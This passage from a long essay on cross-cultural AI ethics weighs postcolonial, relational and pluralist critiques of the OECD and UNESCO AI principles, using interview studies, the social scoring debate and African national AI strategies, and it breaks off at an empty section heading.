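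Extending kinship to machines is harder to combine with the existing principles. The OECD's 2024 provision for overriding or shutting down harmful systems plainly puts humans over machines, and it does so for the sake of safety, which matters to people in every culture. The position paper seeks a middle way between AI as a slave and AI as a tyrant, in which humans and AI care for and support each other. Such a relationship could include the power to stop a dangerous member, as families and communities sometimes must, but anyone who proposes to treat AI as kin has to say who holds that power.

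## What do postcolonial critics say is wrong?

Postcolonial critics trace present inequalities between countries to colonial rule. Many share the relational philosophers' doubts about individual autonomy, but they are more interested in who decides what counts as ethical AI and who profits from it. They could therefore still object to a text that included every value in Ubuntu.

### The argument

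Much of these critics' vocabulary comes from decolonial theory, which has strong roots in Latin America. The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. For example, a country that has been independent for sixty years may still teach its students in the coloniser's language. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) applied the idea to AI governance.

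Critics rarely set out their case step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A few rich states and large firms write the principles for AI.
2. They then present these principles as universal, including to countries that had little say in them.
3. Meanwhile, AI firms take data and cheap labour from many formerly colonised countries, and the principles do little to prevent it.
4. Colonial powers also treated their own outlook as universal, and used it to justify taking what belonged to others.

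The critics conclude that the making of AI principles repeats a colonial pattern of authority over knowledge and resources.

The claim about authorship fits the OECD better than UNESCO, which by Yilma's count took six of its 24 experts from Africa. On the spread of the principles, Mohamed and colleagues use the term "algorithmic dispossession" for policies that concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority, and they include the OECD principles among their examples. They argue that countries that move first gain an advantage, and that poorer ones may end up copying guidelines that don't suit their needs. But they overstate the OECD principles' force when they describe partner countries as enforcing them, because the text has no sanctions.

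Their main example of resistance is the Osaka Track, a 2019 G20 summit declaration on data flows. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign it because, according to Mohamed and colleagues, it did not represent their interests. Responsible AI UK's *Decolonising AI* connects such refusals with the exclusion of developing countries from AI ethics guidelines. Yet at the same summit the G20's leaders, including those of all three countries, welcomed the AI principles. These governments were able to refuse a text, and they refused the one about data rather than the one about values. One summit is limited evidence, but it suggests that they cared more about control of resources than about whose ethics the principles expressed.

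### Firms, data and land

Abeba Birhane (2020) argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* that states led traditional colonialism and used brute force, while technology monopolies now seek similar control through software and infrastructure. In 2016, for instance, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented this as humanitarian work. Birhane objects that the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge about the continent's people.

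Birhane also argues that imported tools often fail in their new setting and crowd out local ones. One of her examples is breast cancer screening. Mammograms work less well in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available, so physical examination works better. Because the difference is medical, a system built around mammograms would fail there even if everybody agreed on its values. She says explicitly that she rejects a business model, not AI in general or even AI from the West.

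Earlier writers had used "data colonialism" as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias (2022), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, mean it literally. They compare the collection of data for profit with the seizure of land that began historical colonialism, and think this data collection could likewise lay the foundations for a new stage of capitalism. In their view, both are colonial because a few people claim a right to the world's resources and present their own outlook as universal reason.

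Birhane, Couldry and Mejias write mostly about companies. To use their work against the OECD and UNESCO principles, a critic must also show that the principles excuse the extraction of data, or at least leave it alone, since principles might also restrain it. Bot Populi's *Artificial Intelligence and the Feminist Decolonial Imagination* makes this kind of argument about the ethical frameworks that large technology firms write, calling many of them "ethics washing", a show of ethics that protects a firm's reputation. *Making data colonialism liveable* discusses regulation, drawing on the jurist Carl Schmitt's account of the relationship between colonialism and international law. The worry is presumably that rules can make extraction orderly without ending it. This is plausible for a text that calls for firms to explain their systems but doesn't address who should own the data, though a critic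 would need to show this clause by clause.

### Two kinds of epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave critics a more precise way to describe the harm. In 2007 she distinguished two kinds of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when listeners give a speaker's word less credit because of who the speaker is. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when gaps in shared concepts make it hard for some people to understand their experience or explain it to others. Yilma thinks the critique of Western AI ethics is mainly about testimonial injustice.

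UNESCO's drafting record shows that China's Harmonious AI Principles disappeared without explanation from the experts' list of initiatives. This was a testimonial injustice if somebody removed them because a Chinese source seemed less credible, but not if somebody found fault with their content. Most accusations of this kind are hard to confirm because a document can show who is missing but seldom why. The OECD's failure to invite any expert from an African institution is another example.

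Collective privacy is a better illustration of hermeneutical injustice. If a hospital studies a few willing families and publishes findings that stigmatise their whole village, the other villagers have a grievance, but they cannot state it under a rule that protects only the people in the dataset. One of the 14 experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* said that privacy laws "only recognize the individual", whereas "from our perspective, privacy includes the collective".

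The governments at UNESCO can't have lacked the concept of collective privacy, because the experts' draft mentioned it before the phrase disappeared. Any injustice from the omission falls on people who later have to make complaints in the Recommendation's terms. Restoring the phrase would help them, but not a delegate whose word carries less weight in the negotiations.

### Wrong values or wrong people?

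Critics who call the principles colonial may be objecting to their content. *Towards decolonising the ethics of AI in education*, for example, argues that two foundational documents on AI in schools develop a Eurocentric system of values. If the values are the problem, choosing better ones should solve it.

A postcolonial critic may instead be objecting to how power is distributed. On this view, the wrong people make the decisions and give too little attention to labour, data and ownership. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, mention contractors in Kenya who read and labelled disturbing text to make AI systems safer. Some reportedly earned less than $2 an hour, while companies elsewhere gained most of the commercial value. Adding solidarity and harmony to the OECD's principles would not change the contractors' pay, the ownership of the models or the OECD's membership.

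Ownership of AI is heavily concentrated. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, and that China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%. Companies produce 55% of notable AI models. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have internet access, which limits what they can build and how far they can take part in debates about AI.

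Recent work puts more weight on power. *Lost in Translation* cites Nemorin and Bonami (2026) for the point that AI is tied to historical inequities and unequal global power. Their work asks what AI ethics would look like if people took the call to decolonise it seriously. *Lost in Translation* also warns of "participatory extraction", in which international bodies or firms consult local people and use their knowledge to improve global systems, but give them no veto. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (2026) similarly calls for Indigenous peoples to have "meaningful authority" over AI that uses their data, languages or knowledge.

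The existing texts touch on these matters. The OECD asks for respect for internationally recognised labour rights, and UNESCO mentions Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data. But the OECD's advice on work is mostly about people whose jobs AI changes or replaces, not the people who label its training data, and Kenya had not signed up to the OECD text by the end of 2023. A short list of principles can't reasonably be expected to redistribute data centres, but it could at least set out what firms owe the workers at the far end of their supply chains.

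### Does it matter where a principle comes from?

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian-born professor of African political thought at Cornell University, argues against much of decolonial theory. His book *Against Decolonisation* is about African politics and ideas rather than AI, but its main argument applies here. Táíwò supports decolonisation in the sense of self-government. He rejects the further demand that former colonies give up every idea or institution with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past" (quoted in Nyamnjoh, *Against Decolonization*, 2024). He thinks this demand insults Africans because it assumes they cannot choose a foreign idea and make it their own.

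Táíwò judges an idea by whether it is valuable now. In a Times Higher Education interview, *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he says that he teaches Kant's racism as part of Kant and keeps reading Kant, who still has something to say about the human condition. The same reasoning applies to accountability. Even if the OECD's idea of it came entirely from Western law and business, a nurse in Lagos whom a hiring algorithm rejects still needs somebody to answer for the decision, and she would lose more than the employer would if Nigeria threw out the principle as foreign.

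Judging ideas by their origin would also count against the critics. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind when they published *Decolonial AI*, and DeepMind also supplied one of the OECD's invited experts. That is no reason to dismiss their paper. If it is wrong to discount an African idea because it is African, the same reasoning seems just as unsound when applied to a European idea, though it does less harm because European ideas are rarely overlooked.

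Táíwò's reviewers reply that he chose the wrong main opponent, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu. Wiredu wanted Africans to examine ideas that colonial rule had imposed and then keep or replace them on "independent grounds". For example, Hull (2023) notes in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name* that Wiredu preferred an updated form of precolonial consensus government to majority rule because he thought only consensus respected everyone's right to be represented in decisions, not merely because it was African. Hull therefore considers Wiredu an ally of Táíwò.

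Hull and Nyamnjoh both accept that the view Táíwò attacks exists, and they find it mainly in the "decoloniality" school of Walter Mignolo and Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni. African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* acknowledges that some people may find Táíwò's picture a caricature, but mentions an encounter with the claim that Africans should renounce "English" names.

The leading critics of AI are mostly closer to Wiredu. Birhane accepts Western technology that serves local needs. Mohamed and colleagues describe several kinds of decolonisation, including one that rejects imitation of the West and another that keeps existing knowledge and adds to it. They want to enrich work on fairness and accountability, not abandon it. Some remarks in *Lost in Translation* are more open to objection. One interviewee said that applying your own ethics to a culture you know nothing about is like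 colonisation. That is a reasonable warning against ignorance, but as a general rule it would prevent outsiders from criticising any unfamiliar practice, however cruel.

Táíwò's argument therefore works against the complaint about content when that complaint rests only on where the principles came from. It is much weaker against the complaint about power, because Ghana's parliament could agree with every word of the OECD principles and still object that Ghana had no part in writing them. Táíwò has reason to sympathise with that objection, since the decolonisation he defends is self-government.

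### Rights against empire

Colonised people used the language of universal rights, often against the governments that claimed to have invented it. Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, a critical review of Táíwò, describes the end of empire as an expansion of a rights-based order. According to Hull, educated West Africans had adopted liberal democracy as their model before British colonial rule began. His most striking example is the Fante Confederation of 1871. Colonial government then suppressed these ambitions. In *Africa's second struggle for freedom*, a lecture text from ASC Leiden, Táíwò calls the colonised "abler defenders of republicanism" than its supposed owners.

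This history makes it hard to call UNESCO's priority of human rights over custom colonial in itself. Ndlovu-Gatsheni would disagree. According to Nyamnjoh, Ndlovu-Gatsheni sees modernity as a European discourse whose appeal conceals slavery and conquest, and he wants Africans to be recognised as a source of authoritative knowledge. Táíwò replies that modernity is a global process, which colonial rule often held back in Africa, and that this view treats it as Europe's own.

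The critics can make a more modest reply. Anticolonial movements chose the language of rights, decided what it meant for them and used it against the people in power. A government that receives a finished list of principles has done none of this. The history supports having common principles, but also the demand to help write them.

Some of the critics' best examples depend on a common standard. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed and tested its tools during elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of harmful practices to places with fewer safeguards. Kenyan and Nigerian voters had less protection than British voters, and anyone who objects to that wants at least one rule to apply everywhere.

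### Is "colonial" the right word?

One objection to comparing AI principles with colonialism is that colonial powers conquered people and killed many of them, while the OECD invites governments to sign a text and sends them questionnaires. The media scholars Segura and Waisbord have similarly objected to the term "data colonialism" because companies collect data without brutal physical violence. They prefer "data extractivism". Couldry and Mejias accept that violence plays a smaller part today, but reply that colonial rule always used many methods, including law and supposedly scientific data collection, and that its core was the claim to other people's resources.

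That reply saves the comparison but makes the concept very broad. Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism can happen anywhere people live and has two centres, China and the West. By that definition, a teenager in Ohio whose phone records her movements is also a victim. They add, though, that the effects are worst where data colonialism overlaps with the legacy of historical colonialism. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose work they discuss, warns against calling every unequal relationship between countries neocolonial. He thinks careless use of the term portrays formerly colonised countries as passive victims, which is close to Táíwò's complaint.

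Low pay for data labelling and some countries' absence from the drafting of AI principles reflect imbalances of power that can be criticised whether or not they resemble empire. Colonial history helps explain why the same countries so often lose out, and why their citizens may be suspicious of a promise to "connect the unconnected".

### Who speaks for the South?

Coarse labels such as "the Global South" make both the complaint about power and the one about culture less precise. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against dividing the world into "the West and the rest". *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* counts China as part of the Global Majority, so the label covers both the country with most of the world's AI patents and countries where most people are offline. Zhang and Lu point out that even within a single country, a well-paid software engineer and an insecurely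 employed content moderator may have very different experiences of AI.

Representation is a harder problem, because some of what officials now present as precolonial tradition may be partly a product of colonial rule. Colonial governments in Africa often ruled through chiefs whom they had chosen for obedience, and they enforced "traditional" laws that many people already considered obsolete. Hull writes that under this system of indirect rule, most Africans could not own land or vote, because the chief held the land and supposedly represented them. Táíwò calls this practice "sociocryonics", the freezing of a society's customs.

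At UNESCO, governments decide who speaks. A ministry that picks one agreeable elder to represent a people's view of privacy is acting uncomfortably like a colonial administrator. The elder may be right about the tradition, but the daughters and tenants who dispute it will be left out of the discussion.

Zhang and Lu suggest basing people's authority more on how much AI exposes them to harm and less on the culture they are supposed to represent. Content moderators and people whom automated systems misclassify would then have a claim to speak for themselves. In their short paper, they don't say who would choose among thousands of moderators, or what should happen when those most exposed disagree.

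## Can one set of principles hold across cultures?

Fairer drafting would not settle which principles are right, because people with an equal say can still disagree. Philosophers have suggested four ways to keep common principles despite such disagreement, and much of this debate is older than AI ethics. Governments could put human rights above culture, look for norms that different traditions support for their own reasons, let each culture interpret shared values in its own way, or work out new principles together through dialogue.

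### The "Asian values" debate

In the 1990s several Asian leaders, most famously Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, argued that their societies put order, family and community before individual liberty. Some governments also appealed to sovereignty, which *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights* (Li, 2004) lists as a separate claim. China's government wrote in a 1991 White Paper that human rights fall "by and large within the sovereignty of each state". In 1995 it accused some countries of applying a double standard and "imposing their own pattern on others".

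Claims about culture and claims about sovereignty need different evidence. If an official says that families in her country make decisions together, someone can check by asking them. Their views are irrelevant to her claim that human rights are an internal affair, because that claim is about who may criticise her government.

The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), written during the debate, found less disagreement than the speeches suggested. No government publicly opposed all human rights. Governments accused of violating what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing, rarely admitted it, and those that did seldom blamed culture. Culture mattered more for "thick" rights, which lack universal agreement, but even there people often disagreed about priorities rather than content.

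Social scoring, in which a state rates people's behaviour and rewards or punishes them for it, mostly belongs in this disputed area. Its defenders can say that they value privacy but value public trust more.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) say they think people exaggerate the conflict between "Eastern" and "Western" values. The paper draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. They argue that misunderstanding accounts for more of the mistrust, and fundamental disagreement for less, than people often suppose.

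Westerners often assume that China cares little about privacy, but in November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards. The Beijing AI Principles, published the same year, call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights". Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and overlook how much European privacy law differs from American law. Language adds to the misunderstanding on the Western side, because few English speakers can read Chinese work on AI, while Chinese researchers usually know English.

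The other example is China's social credit system, which many Western commentators have described as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. According to the research they cite, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues write, it was a collection of separate schemes. Financial institutions gave most of the scores, and many measures were aimed at problems such as fraud and corruption in local government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect there are also real reasons for concern. But people arguing about whether "social credit" violates human rights may be picturing different systems.

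This correction is useful, but the evidence on privacy is weaker than it looks. A ministry that bans intrusive apps is restraining companies, which is little evidence that the state restrains itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves expect deep disagreement to remain about the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and the dispute over state scoring is about that relationship. More recently, Mathias Risse of Harvard described China's regulatory framework as in "ongoing tension with human rights", and perhaps incompatible with them.

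### Human rights first

Pak-Hang Wong, the philosopher who built an ethics of technology on Confucian ideas, asks in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) how "malignant actors" might exploit culture. They can claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. A human rights approach blocks both excuses, because people have the right whatever values are attributed to their culture. But Wong complains that advocates of this approach to AI have neglected cultural diversity, and he holds that the approach needs cultural values for philosophical and practical reasons.

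Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) give a fuller defence in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They point out that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union, and cite evidence of support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. They concede that the language of rights may fail to express some goods, including some collective ones. They claim that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI, but not that it is sufficient.

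Rights also come with institutions, such as courts, that interpret them. Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* criticizes AI ethicists for debating fairness as if it were a new problem and overlooking how courts have interpreted it in real cases. And rights protect people whose own culture treats them badly. The legal scholar Cao argues that cultural exceptions "whittle away" the principle of human rights and harm women most, since many practices that deny women freedom are defended as tradition.

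The main objection is that a rule giving rights priority already takes a side. Coeckelbergh, drawing on Wong, notes that cultures that emphasise the community may not consider individual rights very important. Someone who puts duties to the community first will see "rights prevail over custom" as the other side's opinion, presented as the procedure for settling the dispute. Iran and Russia lost that argument at UNESCO.

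The objection that human rights are not neutral is correct, but it applies to every alternative. A rule that custom prevails favors whoever decides what the custom is. Supporters of human rights should therefore stop claiming neutrality and argue that their rule is better, as Cao does. The conflict between human rights and culture is also smaller than it sounds, because taking part in cultural life is itself a human right, and one of the two main UN covenants of 1966 covers economic, social and cultural rights.

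A harder problem is that rights can conflict, and listing them doesn't settle which should take priority. Canca (2019) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration is a shortcut that doesn't solve the problem.

### The same norm for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could share political principles. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same principles for its own reasons. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extended the idea to human rights. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report his example that Buddhists and Western philosophers can arrive at the same norms of human rights while disagreeing about how special human beings are in the cosmos.

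ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues combine this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamental matters agree about particular cases. They argue that many important agreements, including the treaty banning nuclear weapons, would have been impossible if states had first had to settle their basic ethical differences. So they advise negotiators to seek common rules on practical matters and worry less about shared fundamental values.

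In earlier work, Wong objected that norms reached in this way may be too "thin", with no real moral content. Another philosopher, Søraker, acknowledged a related worry that such agreements may be fragile. Søraker replied, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues agree, that several independent justifications make a norm stronger. For example, if Buddhists lose faith in one argument for privacy, Kantians can still support it for their own reasons.

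That reply works only if people support the norm from within their own traditions. A government may accept a sentence because it doesn't have to act on it, so a diplomat's vote is poor evidence of that support.

Wong's worry about thinness seems to be mostly about vagueness. "No city may take away a child's school place because her father criticised the mayor" is a specific rule, and people can agree on it without sharing a philosophy. "AI should respect dignity" would be thin even if everyone accepted it for the same reasons. Coeckelbergh cites work by Rueda and colleagues showing that people have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

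### One value, several readings

Charles Ess thinks an overlapping consensus requires too much sameness and too little contact. *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism* (Ess, 2020) proposes an alternative, named after a Greek phrase meaning "towards one". Aristotle observed that the word "healthy" has different meanings that all refer to health. An apple is healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health.

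Ess believes that cultures can share a value but interpret it differently. In Germany and the United States, for example, privacy mainly protects the individual, while in China and Thailand it mainly protects the family or group. He applied this idea in ethical guidelines for internet researchers. Norway restricts recording in public places more tightly than the United States does, but both countries' rules reflect what people there expect, so a researcher who follows the local rule respects the same norm in each country.

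Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired UNESCO's expert group, holds a similar view. In TUM IEAI's interview *Reflections on AI*, she speaks of "different articulations of shared values" and says that collectivist and individualist traditions will interpret privacy differently without respecting it any less. She also sets a limit that Ess's theory lacks. Citing a principle of the UN advisory body on AI, on which she served, she calls international law the bottom line for governing AI.

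Pluralism needs a limit because somebody has to distinguish a different interpretation of privacy from a violation of it. For this judgment, Ess relies on *phronēsis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, a skill people develop through practice and correcting their mistakes. Wong objects that people could use Ess's pluralism to justify clear evils, that it tolerates too much, and that it cannot resolve conflicts. Ess largely concedes these points, but replies that people can misuse any doctrine and that wise judges learn from their errors. He also accepts that one must sometimes "take a stand", and his own begins with human freedom, including a right to disobey.

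The appeal to self-correction is the weakest part of this reply, because it assumes a judge who wants to be corrected. A ministry that benefits from its own reading of privacy may never notice the error, and in the meantime the people it watches will be harmed. When Ess insists on freedom, he in effect adopts the human rights position. He would probably not mind, since he calls pluralism only one of several tools, but his theory cannot by itself prevent a local reading from depriving a norm of its meaning. Molotokienė (2026), in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Ess and acknowledges that there is no universally accepted, reliable way to resolve disagreements about values.

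### Principles made through exchange

Coeckelbergh suggests that people should find their common ground through respectful, continuing dialogue, whereas the views so far assume that the norms or values already exist and that people only have to enforce, justify or interpret them. He draws on Raimon Panikkar, a scholar of interreligious dialogue, for the idea that no culture is complete on its own, and on the American philosopher John Dewey for the idea that ethics is experimental and never finished. The common ground could include human rights alongside other values. Coeckelbergh also sees a practical benefit in having ideas from many cultures to try, because AI is fairly new and nobody is sure how to handle it.

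Younas goes further with "cultural co-genesis", the theory that values often arise through exchange between cultures. On this theory, drafters would build a definition of fairness from several traditions from the start, for example distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity, rather than write one and then translate it. Each tradition would have equal weight in shaping the vocabulary and the priorities.

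Of the four positions, only this one explains how a tradition could change a common principle. The nearest real example may be UNESCO's paragraph on the "greater whole", which Ubuntu inspired and governments then reworked.

Coeckelbergh doubts that the world is ready for such dialogue. He sees nationalism, war and rivalry between powers as larger obstacles than culture, and offers a fallback modelled on Thomas Hobbes, in which states accept a few minimal rules because the alternative is worse for all of them. This might keep the peace, but it gives up on shared moral ground. Younas describes co-genesis as an orientation, not a procedure, so it doesn't specify when the dialogue is finished or what participants should do if they still disagree. Dialogue on equal terms also needs some rules before it begins, such as that nobody goes to prison for what they say, and those rules look very much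 like human rights.

### Three scoring schemes

"Social scoring by the state" could mean quite different things. Consider three invented schemes:

- **The debtors' list.** A court lists people who can pay a debt but refuse to. Software stops them from buying first-class train tickets until they pay.
- **The citizen score.** A city uses AI to rate every resident on fines, purchases, friends and online posts. The children of people with low scores lose their places at good schools.
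- **The village scheme.** Villagers vote to award points for helping elderly neighbours. An app run by the village council keeps count, and the points buy small rewards.

None of the philosophers discusses these schemes, so the verdicts below are inferences from their positions.

| Position | Debtors' list | Citizen score | Village scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights first | Permit, if it is lawful, proportionate and open to appeal | Forbid, because it punishes speech and friendship | Permit, if villagers can refuse to join |
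| Overlapping consensus | Leave open, because traditions disagree about public shaming | Forbid, if each tradition has its own reason to | Leave open |
| Ethical pluralism | Permit, as one reading of fairness to creditors | Forbid, if a wise judge finds no shared value in it | Permit, as a local reading of solidarity |
| Exchange between cultures | Leave open until debtors and creditors have both been heard | Forbid, because people who fear for their score cannot speak freely | Permit, if those likely to score badly helped to write the rules |

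All four positions provide grounds for condemning the citizen score, but some grounds are firmer than others. Human rights provide the clearest, because a city could hardly show that punishing a child for her father's posts is necessary or proportionate.

An overlapping consensus against the scheme is also quite plausible. A liberal would object to the loss of freedom. A Confucian could cite the *Analects*, where Confucius says that people ruled by punishments learn to avoid them but gain no sense of shame. But a follower of Legalism, a Chinese tradition that favoured strict rewards and punishments, might admire the scheme. Rawls would ask only people with "reasonable" outlooks to agree. Somebody then has to decide whether Legalism is reasonable, which is the kind of moral judgement the consensus was supposed to make unnecessary.

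Ess's pluralism gives grounds for criticizing the score even if the city says that it reflects a communal understanding of privacy. According to Ess, privacy in China and Thailand protects the family or group. The score exposes the family's purchases and friendships to officials, so it fails even by that collective standard. But the city can reject this argument and keep using the score unless a court or another independent body has the power to stop it.

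The positions differ more on the village scheme. It may be a good way to care for lonely people, but a widow with bad knees earns no points, and neighbours may stop greeting a man who refuses to join. A defender of human rights will ask whether he was really free to refuse, while somebody from a communal tradition may think that neighbours should put a little pressure on each other to help the old. More information about the village would not end that disagreement.

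### UNESCO's rule on social scoring

The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* quotes UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos, who explained the rule against social scoring and mass surveillance without naming any country. She said these technologies are invasive and infringe human rights.

Read literally, the rule in paragraph 26 is stricter than any of the four positions. The paragraph makes no exception for local custom and has no test that could permit a mild scheme. UNESCO does include such a test in paragraph 11, which requires limits on human rights to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. If the debtors' list and the village scheme count as social scoring, paragraph 26 rules out using AI for either.

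But the paragraph does not define social scoring, so a government can support the ban without changing anything. It can label its list of debtors "credit regulation" and its village scheme "community service". The rule is also voluntary. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance.

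UNESCO's members agreed on a general phrase and left the particular cases open, which is nearly the opposite of what Sunstein describes. Their unanimity is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus against state scoring, because the governments may have been rejecting different things.

With a shared definition, the two sides would at least be arguing about the same scheme. The EU's AI Act, for instance, bans social scores that lead to bad treatment if that treatment is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The citizen score would plainly fail that test. The debtors' list might fail too, since train tickets have little to do with unpaid debts, though an official could reply that someone who can afford first class can afford to pay their creditors.

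## Do the principles change meaning when countries apply them?

General words in the two Recommendations, such as "fairness" and "privacy", may be as open to local interpretation as UNESCO's undefined "social scoring". Researchers can check this by asking people what the words mean where they live, or by reading the policies governments write to apply the international principles.

### What 14 experts said

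For *Lost in Translation*, Ozioma Oguine and colleagues interviewed people who knew both AI and a particular culture well. They identified 62 suitable candidates, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Together, the 14 covered Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", and then asked which other values mattered.

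Most participants thought bias was more than a problem of unbalanced data. They objected that AI systems impose one culture's norms on everyone. An expert from Zambia complained that outsiders approve of whatever "aligns with Western values" and then "tell you what is human rights".

They understood fairness more as access and representation than as equal results. "You can't call it fair if people cannot even access it," one of them said. By that standard, a loan app that treats men and women identically is still unfair if half the district has no phone signal.

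Transparency meant being able to question a decision and so come to trust it. One participant described farmers who ask how an AI tool predicts rain and, because nobody can tell them, become uneasy about sharing their data. Explainability, a closely related principle, meant explanations in local languages, with references that people recognise. An expert from New Zealand pointed out that AI systems give very confident answers even when the user cannot check them.

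Finally, participants saw privacy as something families and communities work out together. People share data with those they know and trust, and formal consent forms matter less. Participants also named values not on the researchers' list, including respect, community and collective well-being.

### Translation gaps

Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between what a principle's drafters meant and how people understand it locally. In their model, people interpret a universal principle through their own history, culture, infrastructure and institutions. Sometimes their reading matches the drafters' meaning, but when it doesn't, the gap affects how they govern AI and whether they trust it. A Ghanaian participant gave the example of content moderation, where foreign companies apply their own rules on nudity although local attitudes and laws differ. The participants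 did not reject the five values, and Oguine and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is translating shared values, not defining them.

The interviews cover local interpretations of the principles but not what the OECD's or UNESCO's drafters intended, so they can't measure the gap between the two on their own. In several cases the two seem close. The OECD already asks for information that lets people challenge a decision and, in its first principle, for AI that reduces inequalities. A farmer who wants to question a rain forecast is asking for roughly what the OECD recommends. The gap in that case is between the principle and either the software or the narrower meaning that engineers give to "transparency". A collective reading of privacy, however, does conflict with the OECD's phrase "autonomy of individuals".

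The published evidence on privacy is thin. Both quotations about collective privacy come from one participant, who also made the comparison with colonisation. The paper lists this person under Bangladesh, but in one of the quotations they describe the extended family in Māori culture and say "we talk about us, rather than I". This is probably a labelling error, since two of the 14 participants were based in New Zealand, but it leaves unclear whose culture the finding describes. Oguine and colleagues also do not report how many of the 14 understood privacy this way.

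They acknowledge that their sample is small, that they chose it partly for convenience, and that the experts do not represent their cultures. None of the experts was from East Asia, Southeast Asia or South America.

The question encouraged answers that differed by culture, because an expert who has to define privacy for a particular culture will tend to stress what is distinctive about it. There was also no comparison group to show whether the views were specific to a culture. A farmer in Iowa, for example, would probably also want to know where a rain forecast comes from. The sample did include experts from France and the United States, but the paper doesn't quote them on what any of the five values means.

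Larger surveys can show variation that has little to do with national culture. Zeng (2020), in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, reported on 1,137 Chinese-speaking respondents, most of them apparently in China. They were unwilling to disregard privacy even during the pandemic, but were more likely to accept the use of their facial data when security was a serious concern. Because the respondents all spoke Chinese, this survey can't compare cultures either. Better evidence would come from asking ordinary people the same questions in several countries, including Western ones.

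### Five African strategies

Yilma also examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. He chose these countries because they were the only ones in Africa that had published their strategies in English. Algeria and Senegal had published theirs only in French, and other governments had not released theirs. He looked for values specific to each country, for a broader ethic such as Ubuntu, and for any common African position.

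| Country | What the government wrote about ethics | Sources or models |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius, 2018 | A call for a code of ethics, without naming who should write it | Strategies of mainly OECD countries |
| Egypt, 2019, with a charter in 2023 | Human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency, safety | OECD, UNESCO and EU guidelines, which the charter interprets |
| Ghana, 2022 | A plan to review and circulate existing guidelines | OECD and UNESCO guidelines |
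| Benin, 2023 | A list of "key concepts", including peace, the planet and solidarity | None named |
| Rwanda, 2023 | A promise of practical guidelines | None named |

Yilma found an indirect trace of Ubuntu in Benin's strategy, which lists ideas that scholars associate with Ubuntu but never mentions the word.

Even that trace may have another source, because Benin's drafters may simply have joined two international lists. Their list begins with people, the planet, prosperity and peace, four of the five themes in the preamble to the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. The remaining items are transparency, justice and fairness, accountability, non-maleficence, privacy, benevolence and solidarity. These are mostly the categories from Jobin and colleagues' survey of AI guidelines, in nearly the same order. Yilma supports his reading with a study of Ubuntu in "Benin and Yoruba cultures",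 but judging by its title, the study is about Nigerian novels, so "Benin" may well mean the old kingdom in Nigeria rather than the neighbouring republic.

Accounts of Rwanda's strategy also differ. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that it took a decolonial approach, whereas Yilma found only a vague aim to share "Rwandan perspectives and interests" abroad. Both could be right, since a government can seek independence from foreign technology without naming a local value. The same chapter describes a 2023 Kenyan bill with principles of public good, safety, privacy, accountability, and diversity and inclusion, none of which is distinctively Kenyan.

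### Four regional and national texts

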